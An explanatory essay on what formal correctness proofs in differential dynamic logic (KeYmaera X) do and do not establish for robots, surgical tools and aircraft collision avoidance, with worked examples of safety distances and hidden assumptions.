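# What a correctness proof of robot control code leaves unverified

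## What a proof about robot control code is a proof of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely specified property. Computer scientists developed it for programs and later extended it to machines that move, such as robots, cars and trains, where the property is typically that the machine never hits anything. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in their survey of the field, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. A formal proof is always about a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, not the robot itself, even when a developer announces that the robot is "provably safe".

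In the model, the controller is the program that reads sensor values and chooses commands such as braking or steering. The plant is the physical part, modeled with differential equations, which describe how fast quantities like position and speed change. The model is called a hybrid system because it combines a program that acts in separate steps with a robot that moves continuously.

A proof about the controller alone does not establish how the robot will move. The program only computes outputs from inputs, so a line that sets the braking command to its maximum is equally correct on dry concrete and on ice, even though the robot takes longer to stop on ice. Researchers had already proved that a C program implements its specification of the dynamic window algorithm, an obstacle avoidance method that permits only speeds from which the robot can brake before the nearest obstacle. In *Formal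 Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) modelled the algorithm together with the robot's motion. They point out that the original condition for a permitted speed ignores the reaction time, which is the longest time between two control decisions, including sensor and actuator delays, and is written as ε in proofs. A robot whose program implements that condition correctly could still hit the obstacle, because it keeps rolling until the brakes come on.

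### A robot written as a program

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes its modelling language, hybrid programs, which combine differential equations with ordinary program statements.

| Construct | Effect | Example in a robot model |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | sets x at once to the value of e | `a := −b`: brake fully |
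| `x := *` | sets x to any real number | an obstacle's unknown acceleration |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run | `?(v = 0)`: only when stopped |
| `α; β` | runs α, then β | controller, then motion |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β, with no rule for which | brake or accelerate |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, including none | the control loop |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | x follows the equation for any length of time while Q stays true | `x' = v, v' = −b & v ≥ 0` |

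The condition Q in the last row is the evolution domain. In the braking example it is v ≥ 0, since brakes do not push a robot backwards. Time passes only inside differential equations. A robot on a straight track, with position x, speed v, braking power b and maximum acceleration A, then looks like this:

`( (a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*`

The controller may brake at any time, but may accelerate only if the condition `safe` is true. A clock t starts at zero, and the robot moves for at most ε before the controller runs again. The main work in a ground-robot proof is finding a condition `safe` that ensures the robot always stops in time. The choice sign deliberately leaves open when the robot brakes, so a proof about this program covers every controller that accelerates only when `safe` holds and otherwise brakes. Mitsch and colleagues note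 that a later change, such as a better sensor or a faster algorithm, often needs no new proof because the model already allowed for it.

### The form of a safety theorem

In dL the formula `[α]P` is true when P holds after every run of α, and `⟨α⟩P` is true when P holds after at least one. A safety theorem has the form

`A → [(controller; plant)*] S`

If the assumptions A hold at the start, then S holds after every run of controller and plant, repeated any number of times. Because the motion may stop at any instant and the loop after any round, this means that S holds at every moment. Safety in this sense means that a stated bad event never happens, so a robot that never leaves its charging dock is safe. A liveness theorem, written with `⟨ ⟩` instead of `[ ]`, establishes that the robot can reach a stated goal. Mitsch and colleagues proved both kinds of theorem for their controllers.

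Nobody can check infinitely many runs one by one, so the proof uses an invariant J, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It is enough to prove that A implies J, that if J holds before one round of the loop it also holds after it, and that J implies S.

Platzer's teaching example, a bouncing ball, shows a problem that recurs in robots. The ball has height x and velocity v, and falls under gravity (`x' = v, v' = −g & x ≥ 0`). When it hits the ground, the program sets v to −cv, where c is the damping coefficient. The claim is that a ball that starts at height H always stays between 0 and H. This is false, because the ball may start out moving upwards, or c may be greater than 1, which makes each bounce higher. Platzer adds the assumptions that v = 0 at the start, g > 0 and c = 1. The theorem then holds, with the invariant 2gx = 2gH − v² and x ≥ 0. During the fall,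 both sides of the equation change at the same rate, 2gv. A bounce only flips the sign of v, so v² stays the same. Because v² is never negative, x never exceeds H.

But c = 1 describes a ball that bounces back to its full height forever. Platzer readily admits that no such ball exists, though the theorem is still correct. The other half of the conclusion, x ≥ 0, is also suspect, because it follows directly from the evolution domain, which already contains it. Someone who wrote "the distance to the obstacle is positive" into a robot's evolution domain could prove the absence of collisions for any controller, provided that the robot starts clear of the obstacle. Tests can have the same effect, since a run that fails a test is removed from consideration. Someone reading a safety theorem should therefore check A, the tests and the evolution domain before S.

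### Ways of obtaining the proof

In theorem proving, a person and software build the argument step by step from axioms. KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for dL. It breaks a formula about a large hybrid program into formulas about the pieces. For example, to prove `[α ∪ β]S`, it is enough to prove `[α]S` and `[β]S` separately. The formulas left at the end are arithmetic over the real numbers, which an algorithm can always decide in principle, though the computation needed grows steeply with the size of the problem. Speeds and braking powers can stay in the theorem as symbols, so one proof covers all their values. The drawback is labour, because a person has to supply any invariant the software doesn't find.

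Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that the model can enter from given starting states and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, explains that the exact set usually cannot be computed, because even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can confirm every safe system, or detect every unsafe one, in finite time. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe; otherwise, the model may be unsafe, or the unsafe states may be in the set only because it was enlarged. These tools need little human help, but they typically work with specific numerical values and over a limited time.

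A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero at every permitted start, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases, either during the motion or when the program changes a value. A run from a permitted start can therefore never reach an unsafe state, and proving this doesn't require solving the differential equations. For the bouncing ball, B = v² + 2g(x − H) works. It starts at zero, is positive whenever the ball is above H, stays constant under gravity, and cannot grow at a bounce if c lies between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't need the unrealistic assumption that c = 1. The states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant, so the hard part is finding B, just as the hard part of theorem proving is finding an invariant.

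### Proof, simulation and test

A field test runs one version of the software on the real robot in a real room. A simulation replaces the robot and room with a model, so runs take little effort. A proof also uses a model but covers all of the model's runs. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a top speed. A test fixes it at, say, 2 m/s, while a single proof can cover every speed from 0 to V, for every V. A proof also requires a logical formula that settles exactly what the requirement means, including details that testers can leave open, such as whether a slow bump counts as a collision.

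A single crash in a test shows that a robot is unsafe, but no finite number of clean runs can show that it is safe, because a robot has infinitely many possible situations. Unlike a simulation or a proof, though, a test runs a real robot on a real floor. Neither a simulation nor a proof can reveal that its own model is unrealistic. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) uses as an epigraph the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

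Researchers often describe programmatic policies as "verifiable". These are robot controllers written as short, readable programs instead of neural networks. The word is accurate in the sense that a proof is feasible. An if-then-else statement translates directly into dL as `(?P; α) ∪ (?¬P; β)`, and a short program gives the prover few cases and little arithmetic. A neural network is also arithmetic, but so much of it that the same approach soon requires too much computation. Calling a policy "verifiable" does not mean that anyone has done the proof, and it does not specify the property or the plant. A ten-line steering program alone is enough to prove that the steering angle stays within its limits, but not that the vehicle stays on the road.

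### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argued that verification as a guarantee of how programs perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing against a view he found in Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Fetzer accepted that deduction can settle the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is an abstract, logical structure. But a program in a running computer is part of a causal system, which people can know only through experience and therefore with some uncertainty. He concluded that a proof can be conclusive about the abstract structure or apply to the machine, but cannot do both.

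In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that verification already extended to compilers, operating systems and chips. Fetzer answered that Hoare had made that promise, and that compilers and chips in use are physical things too.

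Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a calmer and more useful reply to Fetzer's argument, from Bevier, Smith and Young. They accept that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its Boolean function, but say the difference is small, and that denying any useful relation between the two means denying that physics is possible. They regard verification as a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. Barwise, a logician, agreed that the theorem is about a model, and he called confusing a model with its object the "Fallacy of Identification". But he denied that this makes verification pointless, because all applied mathematics is in the same position. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that the argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The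 developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full functional proof, still test its timing, the code whose correctness is assumed in the proof, and whether the interface is what they intended. Paulson says software can be like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, so he does not think testing could replace the proof.

Fetzer was right about what a proof is about, but he was wrong to infer that having one gains us little. His point applies more strongly to robots than to the computers he discussed. Engineers build a chip to behave like its logical description, and Barwise judged the models of computers to be "in above average shape". He thought a computer's surroundings were far harder to model, and a proof about a robot has to model the robot's surroundings. Hoare's original sentence included the qualification "in any given environment",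 which was missing from the version Barwise quoted, as the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter to Barwise's column. Platzer, who works in the field, makes the same concession. Renaming the bouncing-ball model's file `car.kyx` and proving the model again would not make any car safer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* attributes to Giuseppe Primiero the view that a physical computing system is correct only if each level correctly implements the levels above it. A robot has to meet more conditions than a computer does, and any of them can fail while the theorem remains true. The theorem has to express what people mean by safe motion. Its differential equations have to fit the way the robot moves, and the actuators have to deliver the modelled braking power within the modelled time. Sensors, and any neural network that interprets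 them, have to report distances and speeds to within the error the proof allows. People and other vehicles have to stay within the limits the model sets for them. Finally, the code on the robot's processor has to issue the same commands as the controller in the proof, including when a learning algorithm or a language model produced that code.

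## How to read the theorem for a robot that must stop in time

Working through one theorem by hand is the quickest way to see what it covers. The ground-robot theorems are good examples because their central formula needs only school physics. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove collision avoidance for a robot among moving obstacles. By 2017, Mitsch and colleagues had extended the work to fifteen theorems, which differ in what counts as safe, how obstacles behave and how well the robot senses and acts.

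### The model

The robot drives forwards on a flat floor, along arcs of circles. In the model it is a single point, and the obstacles are larger to make up for its missing size. The variables are its position p, speed s, direction d (an arrow of length 1) and turning rate ω, plus the position o of an obstacle. The maximum acceleration A, the braking power b and the reaction time ε are as before. As on the straight track, the controller may brake at any time and may accelerate if `safe` is true, but now it accelerates along a new arc of radius r. A robot that has stopped may also stay where it is. Then the robot moves:

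`t := 0; {p' = s·d, s' = a, d' = ω·d⊥, ω' = a/r, t' = 1 & s ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}`

Here d⊥ is d turned by a right angle. Sines and cosines are the more usual way to describe a curve, but they would make the arithmetic at the end of the proof undecidable. The model has no straight lines, but an arc with a very large radius is close enough.

The theorem uses only one obstacle variable, o, although a room has many obstacles. Before testing `safe`, the controller sets o to an arbitrary point. The theorem holds for every such choice, and therefore for each obstacle in the room, as long as the real program tests all of them or at least the nearest one. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that tracks any number of obstacles individually, each with its own top speed. That proof needs an extended logic that KeYmaera X did not yet support, so they used the older KeYmaera.

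### The safe distance

In the worst case, the robot is heading straight for the obstacle, starts to accelerate, and cannot make another decision for the whole of ε. During that time it covers εs + Aε²/2 and speeds up to s + Aε. Braking from this higher speed takes another (s + Aε)²/2b. Adding the two and rearranging gives the condition for obstacles that stand still:

`distance > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs)`

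The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the extra distance needed when the robot reacts late. It consists of the distance the robot covers before the brakes come on, plus A/b times that distance to brake off the speed gained in the meantime.

A robot moving at 1 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, needs 0.25 m to brake from that speed and about 0.16 m more to allow for its late reaction, so it may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is more than about 0.41 m away.

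An obstacle that moves at up to V can keep approaching until the robot has stopped. The robot takes ε to react and (s + Aε)/b to brake, so the required distance grows by V(s/b + (A/b + 1)ε). The example robot takes 0.65 s to stop. If V is 1 m/s, a slow walk, the obstacle can cover 0.65 m in that time, which raises the required distance to 1.06 m.

Both formulas can require more distance than the robot needs. They measure distance as the larger of the gaps in the x and y directions, so the robot has to keep a square around itself free, and the corners of the square are up to √2 times as far away as necessary. The formulas also include the full acceleration A even when the robot would only coast. In a refined theorem, the controller can choose any acceleration and uses that value in the test, which reduces the distance for the example robot at constant speed from 1.06 m to 0.95 m. Another refinement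 reduces the excess distance in sharp turns. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m completes two laps in a second and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started, but the simple formula allows 4 m for that second.

The original dynamic window rule permits any speed up to √(2·distance·b), so it requires a distance of s²/2b. For the example robot, this is 0.25 m instead of 0.41 m. If an obstacle is 0.30 m ahead, the rule permits 1 m/s, but a robot that merely holds this speed for 0.1 s before braking hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s. Proving the rule safe exposed this gap, because the proof fails without the second term.

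### Why the invariant holds

The old rule is still useful, because it is exactly the invariant of the new proof:

`distance > s²/2b`

This condition means that the robot can still stop if it brakes now. The original work mistakenly used it as the test for a decision that the robot cannot revise until ε later.

Each of the three options preserves the invariant. When the robot brakes, its braking distance shrinks at exactly the rate s, while the gap to the obstacle shrinks at s or less, so the gap stays larger. A stopped robot has a braking distance of zero and doesn't move. When the robot accelerates, the gap shrinks and the braking distance grows, so `safe` checks in advance that the invariant will still hold at time ε, the worst moment and the longest the motion can last. The robot can therefore still stop at the end of the round, and the same argument applies to the next one. A gap larger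 than s²/2b is also larger than zero, so there is no collision.

For moving obstacles, the invariant is that the robot has stopped or its distance from the obstacle is greater than s²/2b + V·s/b, where s is the robot's speed, b is its braking deceleration and V is the obstacle's maximum speed. During braking, the gap closes at no more than s + V while the required distance shrinks at exactly s + V, so the invariant continues to hold.

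KeYmaera's *Case Study* states that the results "apply to any control algorithm for ground robots with the same dynamics". This is true only of algorithms whose every decision passes the test `safe`, so Mitsch and colleagues suggest checking other algorithms' decisions while the robot runs. The proof also assumes that the brakes deliver b and that the values of position and speed are exact. Separate theorems, with larger distances, cover weakened brakes and measurement errors.

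### Four meanings of "never collides"

A developer who calls a robot "provably collision-free" may mean any of four properties. The last column gives the distance the example robot needs before it may accelerate.

| Property | What the theorem establishes | Collisions it permits | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never touches an obstacle that stands still | Any collision with something that moves | 0.41 m |
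| Passive safety | The robot never touches an obstacle while it is itself moving | An obstacle runs into the stopped robot | 1.06 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The same, and the robot leaves obstacles enough room to brake | An obstacle that brakes too late, or not at all, runs into the stopped robot | 1.41 m |
| Passive orientation safety | The robot, while moving, never touches an obstacle that was visible when it chose its arc | The moving robot and an obstacle that was not visible collide | 1.06 m, to visible obstacles |

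Passive safety requires a robot to be standing still in any collision, which makes the collision the other party's fault. If everything that moves in a room obeys this rule, there are no collisions. But a robot that stops right in front of someone also obeys it. Mitsch and colleagues wrote in 2013 that such a robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding V²/2b₀ + τV to the distance, where b₀ is the weakest braking power of any obstacle and τ its longest reaction time. The 1.41 m figure applies if the obstacle brakes and reacts as well as the example robot. The first half of the proof shows that the robot always leaves this much room, and the second shows that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop without a collision. The obstacle doesn't have to swerve, since it drives straight ahead in the second half. The theorem doesn't guarantee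 that the obstacle will brake, though, and a person looking at a phone may take much longer than τ to react.

Passive orientation safety is meant for places with lanes, where each vehicle is responsible for what is in front of it. Under plain passive safety, a robot with someone close behind it would have to stop, even if driving on would increase the gap. Under passive orientation safety, the robot is not responsible for obstacles it cannot see, but it must be able to stop before it leaves the area that was in view when it chose its arc. If γ is the angle of its field of vision in radians and r is the radius of the arc, then γ·|r| must exceed the static distance. With a 90° view, the example robot may only take arcs with a radius of more than 0.26 m.

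This condition limits the angle of view but not its range. In the model, an obstacle can be "not visible" anywhere, including straight ahead. The exception therefore covers a person hidden by an open door or standing beyond a weak sensor's range, and the theorem holds even if the moving robot hits them.

### Runs that the model leaves out

It helps to ask what makes each test and each evolution domain true on the real robot. The program can enforce `safe`, and physics ensures s ≥ 0. But the model also contains a test that no obstacle moves faster than V, and nobody enforces that limit in a corridor where children run.

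The evolution domain t ≤ ε, which is easy to overlook, excludes every run in which the controller takes longer than ε to act again. Suppose the example robot has just over 0.41 m of room, starts to accelerate, and its computer hangs for 0.3 s instead of responding within 0.1 s. By then the robot has covered 0.345 m and reached 1.3 m/s. It then brakes, but hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s, faster than it was going when it decided to accelerate. The theorem remains true, because this run isn't in the model. The assumption can't simply be dropped, because without such a bound the control program might never run and no robot would be safe, as Mitsch and colleagues pointed out in 2013.

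Some omissions turn out to be harmless. In the first passive-safety model, an obstacle can change its speed and direction only when the robot makes a decision. Real pedestrians can also do so between those decisions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another theorem in which obstacles can change their motion at any time and any number of times, and the required distance stayed the same.

### Faulty controllers that pass

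Assumptions are more dangerous when they seem reasonable on their own but allow a faulty controller to be proved safe. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) deliberately built two models with such assumptions, both of a car that has to stop for stationary obstacles, and proved them safe in KeYmaera X.

In the first model, the car's perception system may report a new obstacle position in every round, but only at a distance from which the car can still brake. This assumption seems reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper. However, the controller checks only whether the car could reach the obstacle before the next decision, not whether the car could still stop afterwards.

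Say the car stands 1 m from an obstacle and makes one decision per second. The check succeeds, and the car accelerates at 1.8 m/s². A second later it is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, so it would need 0.54 m to stop at the assumed braking power of 3 m/s². A real car would crash. But the next round of the model begins by testing whether the obstacle is far enough away for braking, and it discards every run that fails. The only runs left are those in which the "stationary" obstacle has jumped ahead, so the controller never has to stop in time.

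KeYmaera X accepted the proof because the invariant required only that the car had not passed the obstacle. Selvaraj and colleagues proved a condition that prevents the trick: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the assumptions must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. Meeting this condition requires a stronger invariant, that the car can still brake in time, and with it the proof for the faulty controller fails. The corrected controller's test includes the braking distance after the reaction time, which is the same sum as for the ground robot.

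This trick does not work in the ground-robot model, because the braking option leaves o unchanged. A robot that had come too close would hit the obstacle in some run of the model, and the proof would fail.

In the second model, a safety controller supervises the car's ordinary driving software and overrides it when necessary. Selvaraj and colleagues added the assumption that the ordinary software never requests an acceleration that would take the car farther than its braking distance before the next decision. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this rules out every collision, so the safety controller makes no difference. They check for this mistake by deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again, which is simple enough to ask of any developer. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem is no evidence about the controller.

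### Assumptions that cannot all be true

In the extreme case, the assumptions A contradict each other, so no state satisfies them. An implication `A → …` is true whenever A is false, so the theorem then holds for every controller, including one that accelerates into walls. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. A small mistake can produce one. For example, someone might enter b = −2 because braking is negative acceleration, while another line of the same file requires b > 0.

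Contradictory tests inside the loop have nearly the same effect. If no round can pass them all, the only possible run has no rounds, and the theorem shows only that the robot is safe before it does anything.

A reader can rule out the simplest case by finding one set of numbers that satisfies all of A. For static safety, the example robot standing 2 m from a wall works because its speed is zero, the distance is positive, and it isn't set to spin on the spot. To check the tests as well, a developer can use `⟨ ⟩` in place of `[ ]` to prove that the model has at least one complete round that ends safely. Selvaraj and colleagues caution that this isn't enough. Their model with the superfluous safety controller would pass this check, since many of its runs end safely.

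### A robot that never moves

If the ground-robot model had no option to accelerate, the robot would stand still forever, and proving it safe would be even easier. Liveness theorems guard against models like this, which are safe but useless.

In the simplest case, the robot drives in a straight line to a goal region with no obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues proved that at least one run reaches the region and that no run overshoots it. Near the goal, the robot has to keep to an approach speed v₀, and the region must be wider than v₀ε + v₀²/2b. For the example robot, that width is 0.35 m at an approach speed of 1 m/s, or about 0.11 m at 0.5 m/s. If the region is too small, the robot can only stay put or drive past it.

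A second theorem is about a robot crossing an intersection that an obstacle is also crossing. It requires the obstacle to keep moving at some minimum speed, because no controller could get the robot across if the obstacle stopped in the middle and stayed there.

Both theorems establish that the robot *can* reach its goal, but not that it *will*. A controller that may brake at any time could do nothing but brake, and the robot would never arrive. Mitsch and colleagues therefore restricted the controller further, so that it brakes only when there is a reason to, and proved that every run arrives by a deadline. For the example robot, starting from rest 5 m from the goal region with an approach speed of 1 m/s, this holds for any deadline longer than 6.6 s.

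The liveness theorems use simpler models than the safety theorems, with straight paths and at most one well-behaved obstacle. A liveness theorem could not hold for the passive-safety model as it stands, because freely moving obstacles can block every path the robot tries. Someone who buys a robot with a passive-safety proof therefore still has to test whether it can make progress in a crowd.

### Effort, doors and corridors

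Mitsch and colleagues report how much computation the proofs took on an ordinary 2.4 GHz computer. The proof script contains the hints a person wrote, and KeYmaera X filled in the rest of the proof.

| Theorem | Lines of proof script | Internal proof steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 12 | 30,355 | 89 s |
| Passive safety | 12 | 51,956 | 268 s |
| Passive friendly safety | 45 | 68,620 | 407 s |
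| Passive orientation safety | 15 | 173,989 | 1,006 s |
| Reaching a waypoint | 32 | 46,530 | 125 s |
| Passing an intersection | 234 | 61,878 | 182 s |

Real arithmetic accounts for most of the time in the safety proofs, including 934 of the 1,006 seconds for passive orientation safety. The short scripts make the work look easier than it was because they don't show the effort of finding `safe` and the invariants, which the researchers regard as the most important insight in all the proofs. In 2013, KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but the researchers supplied the invariants by hand.

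Someone planning a building will want to use the formulas in reverse to find how fast a robot may go when the walls are a given distance away. In an appendix, Mitsch and colleagues calculate this speed for a corridor, with obstacles 1.25 m from the robot, and for a door, with obstacles 0.25 m away. The table gives the top speeds, rounded down, for one of their robots (A = b = 1 m/s², ε = 0.05 s) and for the example robot.

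| Situation | Their robot | Example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, obstacles stand still | 1.48 m/s | 1.94 m/s |
| Door, obstacles stand still | 0.61 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Corridor, obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Door, obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

Mitsch and colleagues conclude that the method suits indoor navigation at reasonable speeds. That is fair for static safety, but with moving obstacles both robots go through the door at little more than 10 cm per second. Another of their robots, with A = b = 2 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 s, cannot go through if obstacles may move at 2 m/s, because it needs 0.42 m of room before it may start. Much of this slowness comes from treating the door frame as an obstacle that could move toward the robot. The theorem with individually tracked obstacles allows a top speed of zero for the frame, provided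 that the sensors can tell a door frame from a person.

KeYmaera X checked the formulas but not the appendix, where the table of minimum distances for passive safety wrongly repeats the figures for static safety. For a robot at 1 m/s with A = b = 1 m/s², ε = 0.05 s and obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s, the table gives 0.61 m, whereas the proved formula gives 1.70 m. An engineer who used the table's figure would set the safety distance more than a metre too short.

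## What KeYmaera X proofs have established for real robots and vehicles

The ground-robot theorems hold for any machine that moves as their model describes. Other dL studies started from a particular machine: a surgical robot that its developers had tested on a cadaver, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, the train control system used in Europe, and cars with cruise control. Only the later aircraft and train proofs used KeYmaera X, which appeared in 2015. The rest used the older KeYmaera or its sister program KeYmaeraD, which handles systems with an unlimited number of parts.

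### A surgical robot with invisible walls

In one kind of skull-base surgery, the robot and the surgeon hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted space with planes called virtual fixtures. During the operation, the robot senses how hard the surgeon pushes and moves the tool at a speed that depends on that force. It slows the tool within a set distance of a plane and should stop it at the plane. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues set out to prove that the tool never crosses a plane.

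An earlier controller had kept the tool inside the planes in experiments, but near a plane it slowed the tool in every direction, even away from the plane. The developers wrote a replacement that slows only the movement perpendicular to the plane. It removes the fraction 1 − d/D of that movement, where d is the remaining distance and D is the distance at which slowing begins, and applies this correction for each plane in turn. The developers had noticed an irregularity where planes meet at an acute angle, but didn't know whether it mattered in practice.

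Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a controller that reacts instantly, and used KeYmaera to prove that the tool never crosses a boundary made of a single plane. But the real robot can take up to 18.2 ms to react. A tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time, so it could pass through a slow zone 1.5 mm thick before the controller reacted. They redesigned the controller to calculate the tool's path until the next decision and slow the tool in advance, and proved this version safe for a single plane too.

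With several planes, the proof failed, which led to a counterexample. Suppose two planes meet at 60° and the surgeon pushes the tool from the edge between them, along the first plane and into the second, at 10 mm/s. The correction for the first plane does nothing, because the tool is moving parallel to it. The correction for the second removes all movement at right angles to the second plane. The tool then slides along the second plane, which takes it through the first at 4.3 mm/s. This error doesn't occur when the planes meet at right angles, so tests with only such planes would not have revealed it.

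The final controller multiplies the whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1 instead. Another plane can then slow the tool further but cannot turn it toward the first. The theorem covers any number of planes at any angles in three dimensions, which matters because the surgeon decides how many there are. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps. KeYmaeraD took 70 minutes on a laptop to check it, following a script the researchers wrote by hand.

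The study found a real defect, but it provides weaker evidence that the repaired robot is safe. The 18.2 ms figure comes from the real robot, but Kouskoulas and colleagues do not report running the new controller on it. They also treat the ratio of speed to force as constant, whereas the real robot varies it so that the surgeon can switch between fast and fine movements.

The model sets the rate at which the surgeon's force will change until the next decision, and the controller then uses this rate to choose how much to slow the tool. A real controller can only estimate the rate from past measurements, so if the surgeon's hand jerks toward a nearby plane just after a decision, the tool may cross the plane. The claim that the algorithm is safe "for all possible inputs" is therefore too strong for the real robot. The study also contains no liveness theorem.

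### Advice to airline pilots

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already had to carry. It advises pilots on how fast to climb or descend, but never tells them to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. ACAS X chooses its advice using a huge table of scores, which an optimization program calculated in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the disruption of an unnecessary warning.

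The ACAS X advice table is too large to write into a dL model, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) split the problem in two in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each kind of advice, they proved in KeYmaera that following it prevents a near collision from a particular region of positions and speeds. A separate program then checked whether the table gives that advice only inside that region.

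Suppose a pilot in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min. Accelerating upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 s and has gained 100 ft after 5.6 s. If the pilot takes 5 s to react while staying level, the advice must come at least 10.6 s before an intruder at the same height gets within 500 ft. The proved regions are stricter because they allow for a pilot who first accelerates the wrong way. They also exclude any intruder above the climbing aircraft's path, since a pilot may climb faster than advised.

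The regions depend on several assumptions about the pilot and the other aircraft:

- The pilot complies within 5 s, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4. When the advice strengthens an earlier one, the figures are 3 s and g/3.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
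- ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.

The figures for the pilot come from earlier ACAS X research, not from measurements in this study. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight paths on the grounds that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is a reasonable starting point, but pilots who see another aircraft coming may well turn. Pilots also don't always comply. Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions, and one crew followed air traffic control.

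The check covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a pilot delay of 3 s, the advice at 2.3% of them fell outside the proved region, although some other advice would have been inside it. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advice falls inside the region, so they are not all safe. The 2.3% is also not the probability of bad advice in flight, because the grid doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs.

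*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical case. Two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 ft apart, and will meet in 20 s. The one with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, while the intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. If both carry on, they pass 560 ft apart. But the ACAS X table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot complies at once, the aircraft levels off about 70 ft above its starting height. The intruder arrives at 100 ft above that height, so they pass only about 30 ft apart.

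Later advice could still prevent this near collision. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it. In a similar case from the 2015 study, the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, so the developers began to improve that part of the system.

Many of the billions of counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X can correct its advice as an encounter develops. The 2016 study therefore used KeYmaera X to prove a second set of regions, in which the first advice is acceptable if later advice can still prevent the near collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed pilot behavior. Both extremes assume that the pilot takes 5 s to follow the first advice and that any second advice takes effect after 7 s. The lower figure is for a pilot who barely changes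 vertical acceleration before complying and then does exactly what is asked. The higher figure is for a pilot who may accelerate up or down at g/2 before complying and may then overdo the response. The table is the same in both cases, so a developer who quotes such a figure should also state the pilot model used.

In one of these remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and coming down faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. By the time a second instruction could take effect, even the steepest descent ACAS X can request is too slow to avoid the intruder. An immediate instruction to climb would have worked.

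Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X usually has to interpolate between grid points, and they did not check the interpolated values. They also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. Still, this study came closer to a real product than the surgical one did, because it examined the table from a development version of ACAS X.

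Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which each pilot makes independent decisions, and used KeYmaera X to prove conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. These conditions limit the intruder's acceleration to what the first aircraft can overcome. The theorem guarantees that a suitable manoeuvre exists, but not that ACAS X will advise it or that the pilot will choose it.

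### Trains that must stop before a limit

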